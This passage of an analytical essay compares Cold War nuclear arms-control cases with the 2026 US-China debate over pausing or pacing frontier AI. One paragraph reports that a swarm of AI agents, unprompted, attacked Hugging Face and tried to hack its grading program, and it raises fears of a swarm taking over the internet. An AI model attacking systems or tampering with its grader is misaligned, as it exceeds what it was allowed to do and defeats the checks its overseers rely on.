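In August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though underground tests remained legal. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, told the Senate that the United States was vastly superior and was increasing its lead every day, according to Time's *The Atomic Arsenal*. He testified that the treaty would maintain that superiority rather than diminish it, according to Realtime1960s' *Highlights of Secretary McNamara's Senate Testimony Today*.

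Supporters of a nuclear test ban had already argued that it would protect the American lead. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara* lists this among their claims, alongside a lower risk of other countries getting the bomb. The reasoning is that a country needs tests to develop new warheads, so a ban does most harm to whichever country has more left to learn. The Joint Chiefs, who head the American armed services, were sceptical.

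Supporters and opponents of the nuclear test ban treaty both asked whose lead it would freeze, and American officials disagreed about the answer. McCone (1963), in *Draft Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence McCone*, warned that a ban would preserve a Soviet lead in the heaviest weapons, those with yields from 13 to 100 megatons. Time's *Of Treaties & Togas* reported that General Thomas Power, who commanded America's nuclear bombers and missiles, doubted that the country could or would keep its superiority under the treaty. One of the Joint Chiefs' conditions for a limited ban, set out in the Office of the Historian's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*, was that the Soviet Union have no significant advantage in nuclear technology on the day of ratification.

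Moscow signed the treaty even though it was behind overall, but the treaty required little of it. The Soviet government told Chinese critics that it could still test underground and enlarge its stockpiles, according to a reply quoted in a Senate debate reproduced in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. It then withdrew an earlier offer to allow two or three inspections under a complete ban, according to an official history held by the LBJ Presidential Library (2025). *Nuclear Powers Sign the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (Gerber, 2023) notes that underground testing increased after the treaty. The American lead in missiles disappeared within a decade, but the treaty did not limit missiles.

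### Johnson's missile freeze, 1964

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that both countries explore freezing the numbers and kinds of their long-range nuclear missiles and bombers. Of the four cases, this is the closest to a freeze on AI, because it would have stopped improvements as well as growth in numbers.

The American lead was enormous. Richard Nixon later recalled a ten-to-one advantage during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Officials also expected to stay ahead. In the same month as Johnson's proposal, McNamara described a force so superior that it could destroy the Soviet Union and communist China together, as quoted in American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

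Johnson's proposed freeze would have preserved American superiority, and the Soviet Union refused it because the Soviets were behind, according to *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger, 2016). This shows why it can be hard to get a trailing rival to consent to a freeze. Johnson didn't publicly present the freeze as a way to stay ahead, and an Office of the Historian document from early 1964 lists it as one of many options, including across-the-board cuts.

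Washington badly underestimated how fast the Soviet Union would add missile launchers without a freeze. In December 1966 McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have at most about 550 intercontinental missile launchers by mid-1968, against 1,054 American ones. *A Glimpse of Nixon's Strategic Arms Concerns* (Nixon Foundation, 2016) describes a White House memorandum that put the Soviet total for 1968 at 900, 64% more than McNamara's maximum, and forecast 1,100 to 1,500 by 1970. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 launchers and the United States still had 1,054.

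A freeze in 1964 would therefore have served American interests far better than officials realised. If they had foreseen the Soviet build-up, they would have had good reason to offer Moscow something in return for a freeze.

### Multiple warheads, 1969 to 1972

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and sends each to a different target. The United States first tested them in August 1968 and the Soviet Union in the summer of 1973, so the American lead was about five years.

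MIRVs also made it more tempting to strike first, because one missile could destroy several of the enemy's missiles in their silos. In 1969 Gerard Smith, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to "stop where we are". His plan would have frozen the number of missile launchers and banned MIRVs and anti-ballistic missile (ABM) defences. His agency predicted that by 1978 the Soviet Union could put eight warheads on each of its largest missiles. With 400 such missiles, it could aim 3,200 warheads at the American silos.

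Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, expected MIRVs to restore American superiority. Nixon forbade Smith to make the proposal and said in 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves". In June 1972, Kissinger told senators that the United States would keep its lead in warheads while the coming agreement was in force, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

Each government did propose a partial ban on MIRVs in April 1970, during the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT).

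| | Flight tests | Production | Deployment | On-site inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American proposal | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Required |
| Soviet proposal | Allowed | Banned | Banned | None |

The Americans were a few months from finishing their MIRV tests, and the Soviets hadn't started. A ban on testing would therefore have held the Soviet Union back while American factories went on producing MIRVs. Under the Soviet proposal, the Soviet Union could have caught up through testing while the United States stopped production.

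Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger designed their offer to satisfy Congress and be unacceptable to Moscow. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of talking points defending the final agreement, instead blames the Soviet Union for rejecting a ban on the activities that were easiest to verify. A government study in the National Security Archive partly supports the technical point. It found that a ban on deployment alone could be checked only by very intrusive inspections, so any ban needed to cover tests. The American demand for on-site inspection is harder to defend. In another document from the archive, a presidential advisory committee thought the United States could monitor a test ban adequately by itself, and pointed out that Washington had never offered one without such inspection.

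The SALT I agreement, which the two countries signed in May 1972, limited missile launchers for five years but did not restrict MIRVs. Kissinger changed his mind about MIRVs within a year. In April 1973 he warned Nixon that unlimited MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage, and in May he asked Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev not to test them on land-based missiles while SALT I lasted. Brezhnev flatly refused. That August Kissinger called the American position on MIRVs "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

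The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. That November, it and the United States provisionally agreed that each could put MIRVs on 1,320 missiles. According to Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009), Kissinger told reporters in December that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs. Arms Control Wonk (2016) said such regrets lacked candour because the main participants had known perfectly well what would follow.

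### How well the cases fit

| | Baruch Plan | Test ban | Missile freeze | MIRVs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American lead | A monopoly | Large overall, but behind in the heaviest warheads | Very large in missiles and bombers | About five years |
| What officials expected | A monopoly of three to 20 years | A growing lead, according to McNamara | Continued superiority | Continued advantage in the White House, erosion in Smith's agency |
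| Did they argue that a limit would preserve the lead? | Not openly | Yes, though others disagreed | Not in public | Smith argued that it would prevent a Soviet threat; the White House saw it as giving up an advantage |
| Moscow's answer | Refused | Signed | Refused | Proposed terms that let it catch up |
| What happened to the lead | Ended in 1949 | Missile lead gone by 1972, for other reasons | Gone by 1972 | Soviet deployment from 1974 |

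The MIRV case fits the argument best, mainly because the same two men who had refused a limit when they expected an advantage sought one in 1973, when they expected to lose that advantage. They were too late, because Moscow had no reason to stop just before its first tests.

The test ban fits the argument worst. McNamara supported it while saying the American lead was growing every day, and Moscow signed despite being behind. But both sides gave up little, because the treaty let American factories keep building the missiles McNamara was counting on and Soviet scientists keep testing underground. The missile freeze is a more substantial counterexample, since Washington proposed to stop a race it expected to keep winning. Nobody can be sure Washington would have gone through with the freeze if Moscow had agreed.

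The argument fits the Cold War record better when applied to one kind of weapon at a time. In 1972 the United States had no plans for more land-based missiles and the Soviet Union was adding them quickly, so the United States wanted to limit launchers. It did not seek to limit MIRVs, where it led. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds similar motives in the ABM Treaty, also signed in 1972, and argues that governments have used arms control to gain an advantage as well as to disarm and to make war less likely. So a country can propose a freeze in one field and race in another, as the United States might do with models and chips.

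Soviet choices were more consistent. Moscow did not accept a limit in any of the four cases that would have kept it permanently behind in a weapon it could build. It signed SALT I after catching up in missiles, and the agreement allowed it about 1,600 land-based launchers to America's 1,054. The OSD Historical Office, which writes the Pentagon's official history, says the unequal limits were meant to balance America's advantages in warheads, accuracy and MIRVs.

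### Monitoring that exposes too much

The main rival explanation is that governments failed to agree because they couldn't check on one another safely. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that fear of cheating can't be the whole problem, because a country could let inspectors look everywhere. But inspectors who can prove that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to expose cheating without endangering the country being monitored.

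In their model, one country promises not to arm. In each short period it could secretly try anyway, at a cost *k*, with a chance λ of obtaining the weapon. If the attempt fails, the other country detects it with probability τ. An agreement that relies only on spies and satellites is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − *k*.

S is what the two countries save by avoiding conflict or an arms race. G is how much better off a country that cheats would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. δ is the weight given to the next period and is just below 1.

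Suppose that G is five times S, and ignore *k* and δ. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the agreement holds as long as the chance of detection is at least 21% per period. At a 10% chance of success, the required chance of detection rises to 44%, and at 20%, detection has to be certain. These invented numbers illustrate why weapons that a country can build quickly are hard to limit.

Coe and Vaynman use this to explain the arms agreements made between the world wars. Countries limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards where spies could see them. They couldn't agree to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, but Britain opposed inspections, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen.

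Better monitoring can make it possible to verify a ban without exposing other military secrets. In the 1980s, American officials first wanted inspectors to go anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised they couldn't accept such inspections at their own sites. The 1987 treaty instead used measures such as a sensor at a missile factory, which could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

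Coe and Vaynman use the same theory to argue that the 1964 freeze failed because satellites could not yet count missiles well enough without inspectors, and that SALT I succeeded because by then they could. Moscow had also caught up by 1972, so comparing the two cases can't show whether better monitoring or Soviet parity made the agreement possible. Johnson pressed for talks in 1967, when American experts already thought satellites could monitor a ban on flight tests, but the Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, kept changing the subject. Kieninger attributes this to the Kremlin's wish to reach parity first. Poor monitoring may have been enough to stop the freeze in 1964, but it explains the later delay less well.

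In the MIRV case, verification was partly an excuse. If Nixon and Kissinger asked for inspections because they knew Moscow would refuse, the disagreement was about the US lead, even though it looks like one about monitoring in the negotiating record.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the desire for superiority doesn't by itself prevent agreements, because even a government that wants to be superior should be willing to bargain if that gets it there at less expense. Smith had such a bargain in mind. He thought Moscow might stop its missile build-up only in exchange for a halt to MIRV tests. But a bargain is possible only if the leading government values its lead less than what the other side would offer for it. Nixon thought America's lead in MIRVs would last, so he had little reason to give it up for what Moscow might have offered.

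### Fallout, rivals at home and the armed services

Public fear of radioactive fallout would explain why the test ban stopped the tests that spread fallout most widely and let underground ones continue. So would verification, because countries could detect tests in the atmosphere without inspectors. Pressure for testing on both sides had also ended an earlier moratorium despite the fear of fallout, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, public opinion would probably not have been enough without the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's need to escape the cost of the arms race.

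The two governments may also have used arms control to contain other countries' challenges to their joint dominance, as Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach*. That would help explain why Moscow signed the test ban while it was behind, and why China objected.

In the MIRV case, domestic pressure favoured a limit. In 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging an immediate halt to the deployment of new offensive and defensive weapons. That pressure explains why Nixon made an offer, but not why he made one that Moscow was bound to reject.

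The armed services had their own interests, and the Joint Chiefs approved Johnson's negotiating position for SALT only after the first MIRV test. In 1969 the forecasts tended to match what each institution wanted. Smith's agency, which existed to limit arms, predicted that the lead would erode, while the White House, which wanted MIRVs, expected it to last. Officials may have chosen a policy first and then a forecast to suit it. McNamara's claim of a growing lead is open to the same doubt, since he was trying to win votes for a treaty.

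### What carries over to AI

Four cases chosen because they bear on the argument can't show how often leading powers behave this way. They leave out the times when the United States was ahead and nobody seriously proposed a limit. They aren't independent, because McNamara was involved in two of them and both SALT and the 1964 freeze concerned the same missiles. They also can't show what the Soviet Union would have done if the United States had made better offers. Kieninger calls 1969 a unique opportunity to stop the arms race, but accepts that nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would have agreed to Smith's plan.

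A limit on AI would also be harder to arrange than a limit on these weapons. Nixon could have ordered a stop to MIRV tests because the government was the only customer. American AI developers are private companies that sell their models to the public, so a lasting freeze would probably need legislation and would cost them revenue.

Negotiators would also have much less time today. Nixon took office in January 1969 and the American MIRV tests ended in the summer of 1970, so Smith had about 18 months at most to arrange a ban. The SALT negotiations took 30 months, more than four times the current American lead in AI. If a model with a dangerous new ability appeared in the United States today, China might have a similar one before negotiators had agreed on what to ban.

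An AI freeze would also be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos. Satellite images showed how many silos there were, but not how many warheads each missile carried, which is why a ban on multiple-warhead missiles (MIRVs) had to come before testing was complete. Data centres pose a similar problem, as aircraft factories did in the 1920s, because the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might also learn how the developer trains its models. The leader would have more methods to lose, so it could have the most to fear from inspections even though it has the most reason to want a freeze.

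## Comparing the argument with what Washington and Beijing say and do

In the autumn of 2026, Americans who spoke publicly about the AI race with China took four main positions. Some wanted to race because they thought a pause would let China get ahead. Some wanted to lengthen the lead and use the extra time to make AI safer. Others wanted both countries to stop, and some thought the United States could slow down alone. Each position relies on a belief about the lead, although few people stated that belief as a forecast.

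### Four American positions

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress wanted to race. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A week later House Speaker Mike Johnson said that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium and that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to Global Times. President Trump said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). He had promised in 2025 that America would win.

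Dario Amodei wants to keep the lead as long as possible and use some of it to work on safety. In his September essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had, unprompted, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two of research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

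Amodei also proposed four levels of cooperation with China, according to The New Indian Express column *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. They range from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause, which he lists but rejects. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, which he compares to the SALT agreements on missiles. The column objects that nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement the way satellites can count missiles.

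In the meantime he wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible" by restricting chip sales and cracking down on smuggling and unauthorised distillation, as NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports. In May, Anthropic had given two further reasons for wanting a long lead. It said that close competition pushes companies to release models without proper precautions and makes governments reluctant to regulate them, and that safety talks with China are more likely to succeed if the United States is far ahead.

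The plan's weak point is how much time it can provide for safety research. Amodei wants a year or two, which the 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic hoped for would roughly cover. But today's lead is about six to ten months, even counting unreleased models, and a 24-month lead looks out of reach by 2028. Amodei says democracies can't slow down by more than their lead, so by his rule they can't yet take a year or two unless China slows down too.

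Supporters of a halt include Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the danger of losing control. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's plan for the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If talks failed and Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

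Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants a treaty whether or not the lead is shrinking. His plan starts with a unilateral pause, so negotiators would have to finish before China caught up. China would take perhaps seven to twelve months to catch up, whereas the first SALT talks took 30 months.

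The case for a unilateral US slowdown comes mainly from analysts outside government. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States may not need an agreement to regulate its developers, because Chinese developers depend so much on American progress.

| Position | Held by | Belief about the lead | What it needs from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Trump, Bessent, Johnson | A pause would lose it | Nothing |
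| Lengthen the lead and use it for safety | Amodei, Anthropic | Controls on chips and distillation can lengthen it | Cooperation later, if possible |
| Halt together | Lifland | Too short to make AI safe | Agreement to a slowdown |
| Slow down alone | ChinaTalk | Much of it would survive, because China follows | Nothing |

None of these people wants a freeze to preserve a shrinking lead. In this debate, that argument comes mostly from Chinese critics, who attribute it to Americans. Amodei comes closest when he writes that coordinated pacing would gain time without sacrificing the American lead, but he treats keeping the lead as a condition of pacing rather than the reason for it.

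### Why officials who fear for the lead refuse a freeze

On a simple reading of the selfish argument, American officials should have become more interested in a freeze during 2026. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported in July that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks after Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. In 2022, some experts had put it at three years or more. But seven weeks after Chow's report, Bessent ruled out a pause.

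Some of the contradiction is only apparent. Bessent and Johnson said America would lose its lead by pausing, not that the lead would shrink if both countries carried on. Someone who believes the lead would grow in a race and disappear in a unilateral pause should want to race. Bessent may believe something like this. In November he said China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

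Officials also doubt that China would comply. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, finds some hope in Bessent's remark, because he ruled out a pause on the assumption that China wouldn't join one. If China offered to join, he might change his mind.

The invented payoffs from the earlier worked example can be used to calculate how much doubt about China's compliance would justify a refusal. Suppose that if China cheated without being caught, the United States would end up five months behind and still face the 15% risk of a race. Washington should then sign if it thought China at least 47% likely to comply and expected its own lead to shrink to two months, but it would need to be about 80% confident if it expected the lead to stay at seven months. Distrust of China therefore explains the refusal much better if officials also expect the lead to last.

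Washington could have tested its doubts by asking Beijing to limit training. According to a Reuters report cited by the Center for American Progress, American officials planned to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that American and Chinese developers "police themselves", but neither proposal would limit training. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, as quoted by VOA. That objection would stand even if China complied perfectly.

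A third explanation is that officials don't think a catastrophe is likely. Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" after Amodei's essay, according to The New Indian Express, though he later said the technology had "some bad elements" and needed watching. Officials who see little danger would expect a freeze to add little safety. But this can't explain the refusal by itself, because in the worked example a country whose lead is about to shrink to two months prefers a freeze even when racing carries no risk. If the lead would stay at seven months, risk-free racing would be slightly better than a freeze, and the benefits of new models would add to racing's advantage.

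The explanation that best fits officials' conduct is that they think they can change the trend. In the selfish argument, a declining leader chooses between racing and freezing, but it can also race while holding its rival back. After Kimi K3, American officials accused Chinese developers of distillation. The FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber security agency issued a joint warning about it in September, and in November the Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. If such measures work, they suit a selfish leader better than a freeze does, because American models keep improving and Washington doesn't need Beijing's consent. The selfish case for a freeze is strong only once a leader is losing ground and has run out of acceptable ways to slow its rival down.

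### What their conduct suggests about their motives

Officials describe the stakes in nearly absolute terms. Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". The administration hasn't always acted as if this were true. In September, NDTV reported that the administration had held back from tougher action on chip smuggling in Southeast Asia and from sanctions on companies that had distilled American models. China could retaliate against such measures by restricting rare earths, which manufacturers need for missiles and drones. Beijing had guaranteed the supply of rare earths in a 2025 truce, in return for lower tariffs.

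Chip policy shows the same mixture. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, but warned that China would then make its own, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured sales, while Bessent is more hawkish. If the administration thought everything depended on the lead, it would presumably have settled the chip question sooner. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official quoted by NDTV, says both countries' leaders have to weigh AI against their other concerns, including rare earths and the war in Iran.

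The administration has also restricted American companies more than its speeches suggest. The Center for American Progress describes a secret system that amounts to licensing frontier models. The government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, but Chinese open-weight models are exempt.

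None of this slowed training, so it was neither a freeze nor pacing. But it shows that officials were willing to put American companies at a disadvantage when they saw a specific danger, even without matching limits on Chinese companies. By ChinaTalk's reasoning, delaying releases may not have narrowed the US lead, because Chinese developers also had to wait for new models to copy.

Critics also suspect the companies' motives. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race among AI companies and preparing to go public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. But rules can protect companies that are already ahead, and the New Indian Express column answers him by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in a well-known paper that industries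 usually bring about the regulation they get.

Li Yong, a Chinese trade researcher quoted by Global Times, starts from nearly the opposite premise. He considers the call for a slowdown a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments haven't given them an overwhelming edge. If a company has a selfish motive for wanting a slowdown whether or not it is winning, the motive is weak evidence about its sincerity.

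A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its concern about safety than requests that would help its business anyway. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and so lost time against OpenAI as well as China. Its requests for tighter chip controls and action against distillation would help its business even if it had no worries about safety. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Anthropic is itself racing to superintelligence, and that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful companies can make the risks very small. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but people outside the company can't easily tell what would persuade it.

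### What Beijing says

Two days after Amodei's essay, a spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry, Guo Jiakun, was asked about it. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance and that all parties should work together. He was rejecting an essay that called for restrictions on China as well as a slowdown. Guo didn't say how Beijing would respond to an offer to slow down equally, and neither Trump nor Bessent had made one.

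State media were blunter, with a Global Times editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times. Chinese experts then argued in the Global Times that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop were all trying to contain China. Li said both camps treated AI as the key to preserving American hegemony. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, said Americans always assume that other countries would do to them what Americans would do to others. Beijing probably finds these comments in a state-run newspaper useful, but it isn't bound by them.

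A country that expects to catch up should refuse any deal that fixes today's ranking, call such proposals a trick, and demand access to chips. It can still discuss dangers that threaten it too, as long as the talks don't affect the competition. Chinese statements match this closely. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over the AI industry. Before the September talks, the state broadcaster CCTV published a post that many observers took as Beijing's conditions. In it, CCTV called on the two governments to distinguish genuine security threats from "merely technological competition", and on the United States to prove that any rules would bind its own companies.

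The Center for American Progress thinks Washington has already met most of the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI, and Illinois will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

Chinese officials might say much the same if they expected to fall further behind, since they would still want chips and would be unlikely to admit weakness. But they would then gain from a mutual freeze, so they ought to show some interest in one, at least in private. Their public hostility to a slowdown is therefore mild evidence that they expect to narrow the gap.

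Evidence of what China really expects is mixed. Anthropic reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies worry about falling further behind because they lack compute, while those in China who call export controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media. Anthropic wants those controls, so it has a reason to emphasise the worries. On the other side, Bessent says China has ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it is trying to build its own. A government that expected the race to be decided in 2028 would probably buy every good chip it could get. Beijing is behaving more like a government that expects a long race and thinks its position will improve with time.

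Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Unlike compensation, which would make an agreement more attractive to Beijing, this threat would leave Beijing worse off if it refused. China could retaliate, though. Besides the rare earths, it supplies many components in American data centres, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV.

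Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, asks what cooperation would consist of under Amodei's approach if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier compute. Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that Washington was asking them to help manage the AI race while preventing China from winning it.

The two sides have more in common in their fear of an accident. President Xi Jinping has said that AI must always remain under human control, and the head of China's Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI's security risks. The Center for American Progress suggests that the Communist Party has a selfish reason for this concern, because a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten its rule. The party probably thinks a hurried American developer is the most likely source of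 such an AI.

If that is right, Beijing has a reason to want American developers to slow down, but not yet a reason to restrain its own. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks Washington could influence China by honestly showing what it has observed, especially in the Hugging Face attack. A New Indian Express column draws a similar lesson from Roussel's race model, in which a follower that is racing will pause if it comes to fear catastrophe more, but not because it is short of chips. By the column's count, Amodei's essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

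### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in 2024. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed at their September meeting to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. They also started a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "superintelligence". Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

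The Center for American Progress had hoped the two governments would define a threat serious enough to justify pacing and set up a working group on how to do it. Bessent's agenda for November was more modest. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about their differences.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

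VOA notes that this understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. A person would still be involved but might decide very little.

The understanding also places no limit on development, so both countries could honour it while training new models as fast as they can. Bessent told CNBC, according to The Straits Times, that it had "nothing to do with competition". Like the test ban of 1963, the understanding required neither side to give up much of what it was relying on. Leaders could accept it whether they expected to gain or lose ground, so their agreement is hardly evidence that either would accept a freeze.

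The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI. "Problem is, it may be too super," he said of superintelligence. KJZZ calls the announcement a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would cover, when negotiators would write them or how they would apply to each country.

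The timing doesn't fit the selfish argument. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to compute, which improved the outlook for the American lead and should have made a limit less attractive to Washington. Trump was also under pressure from growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If the outages changed his mind, he was reacting to harm that voters could see rather than to a forecast of the lead. But only days before, he had told the Shenzhen summit that he opposed anything that would control or stifle the technology, so the guardrails seem unlikely to include a cap on training.

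Reuters expected Trump and Xi to meet for a fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December, which would give them an early chance to say what the guardrails are.
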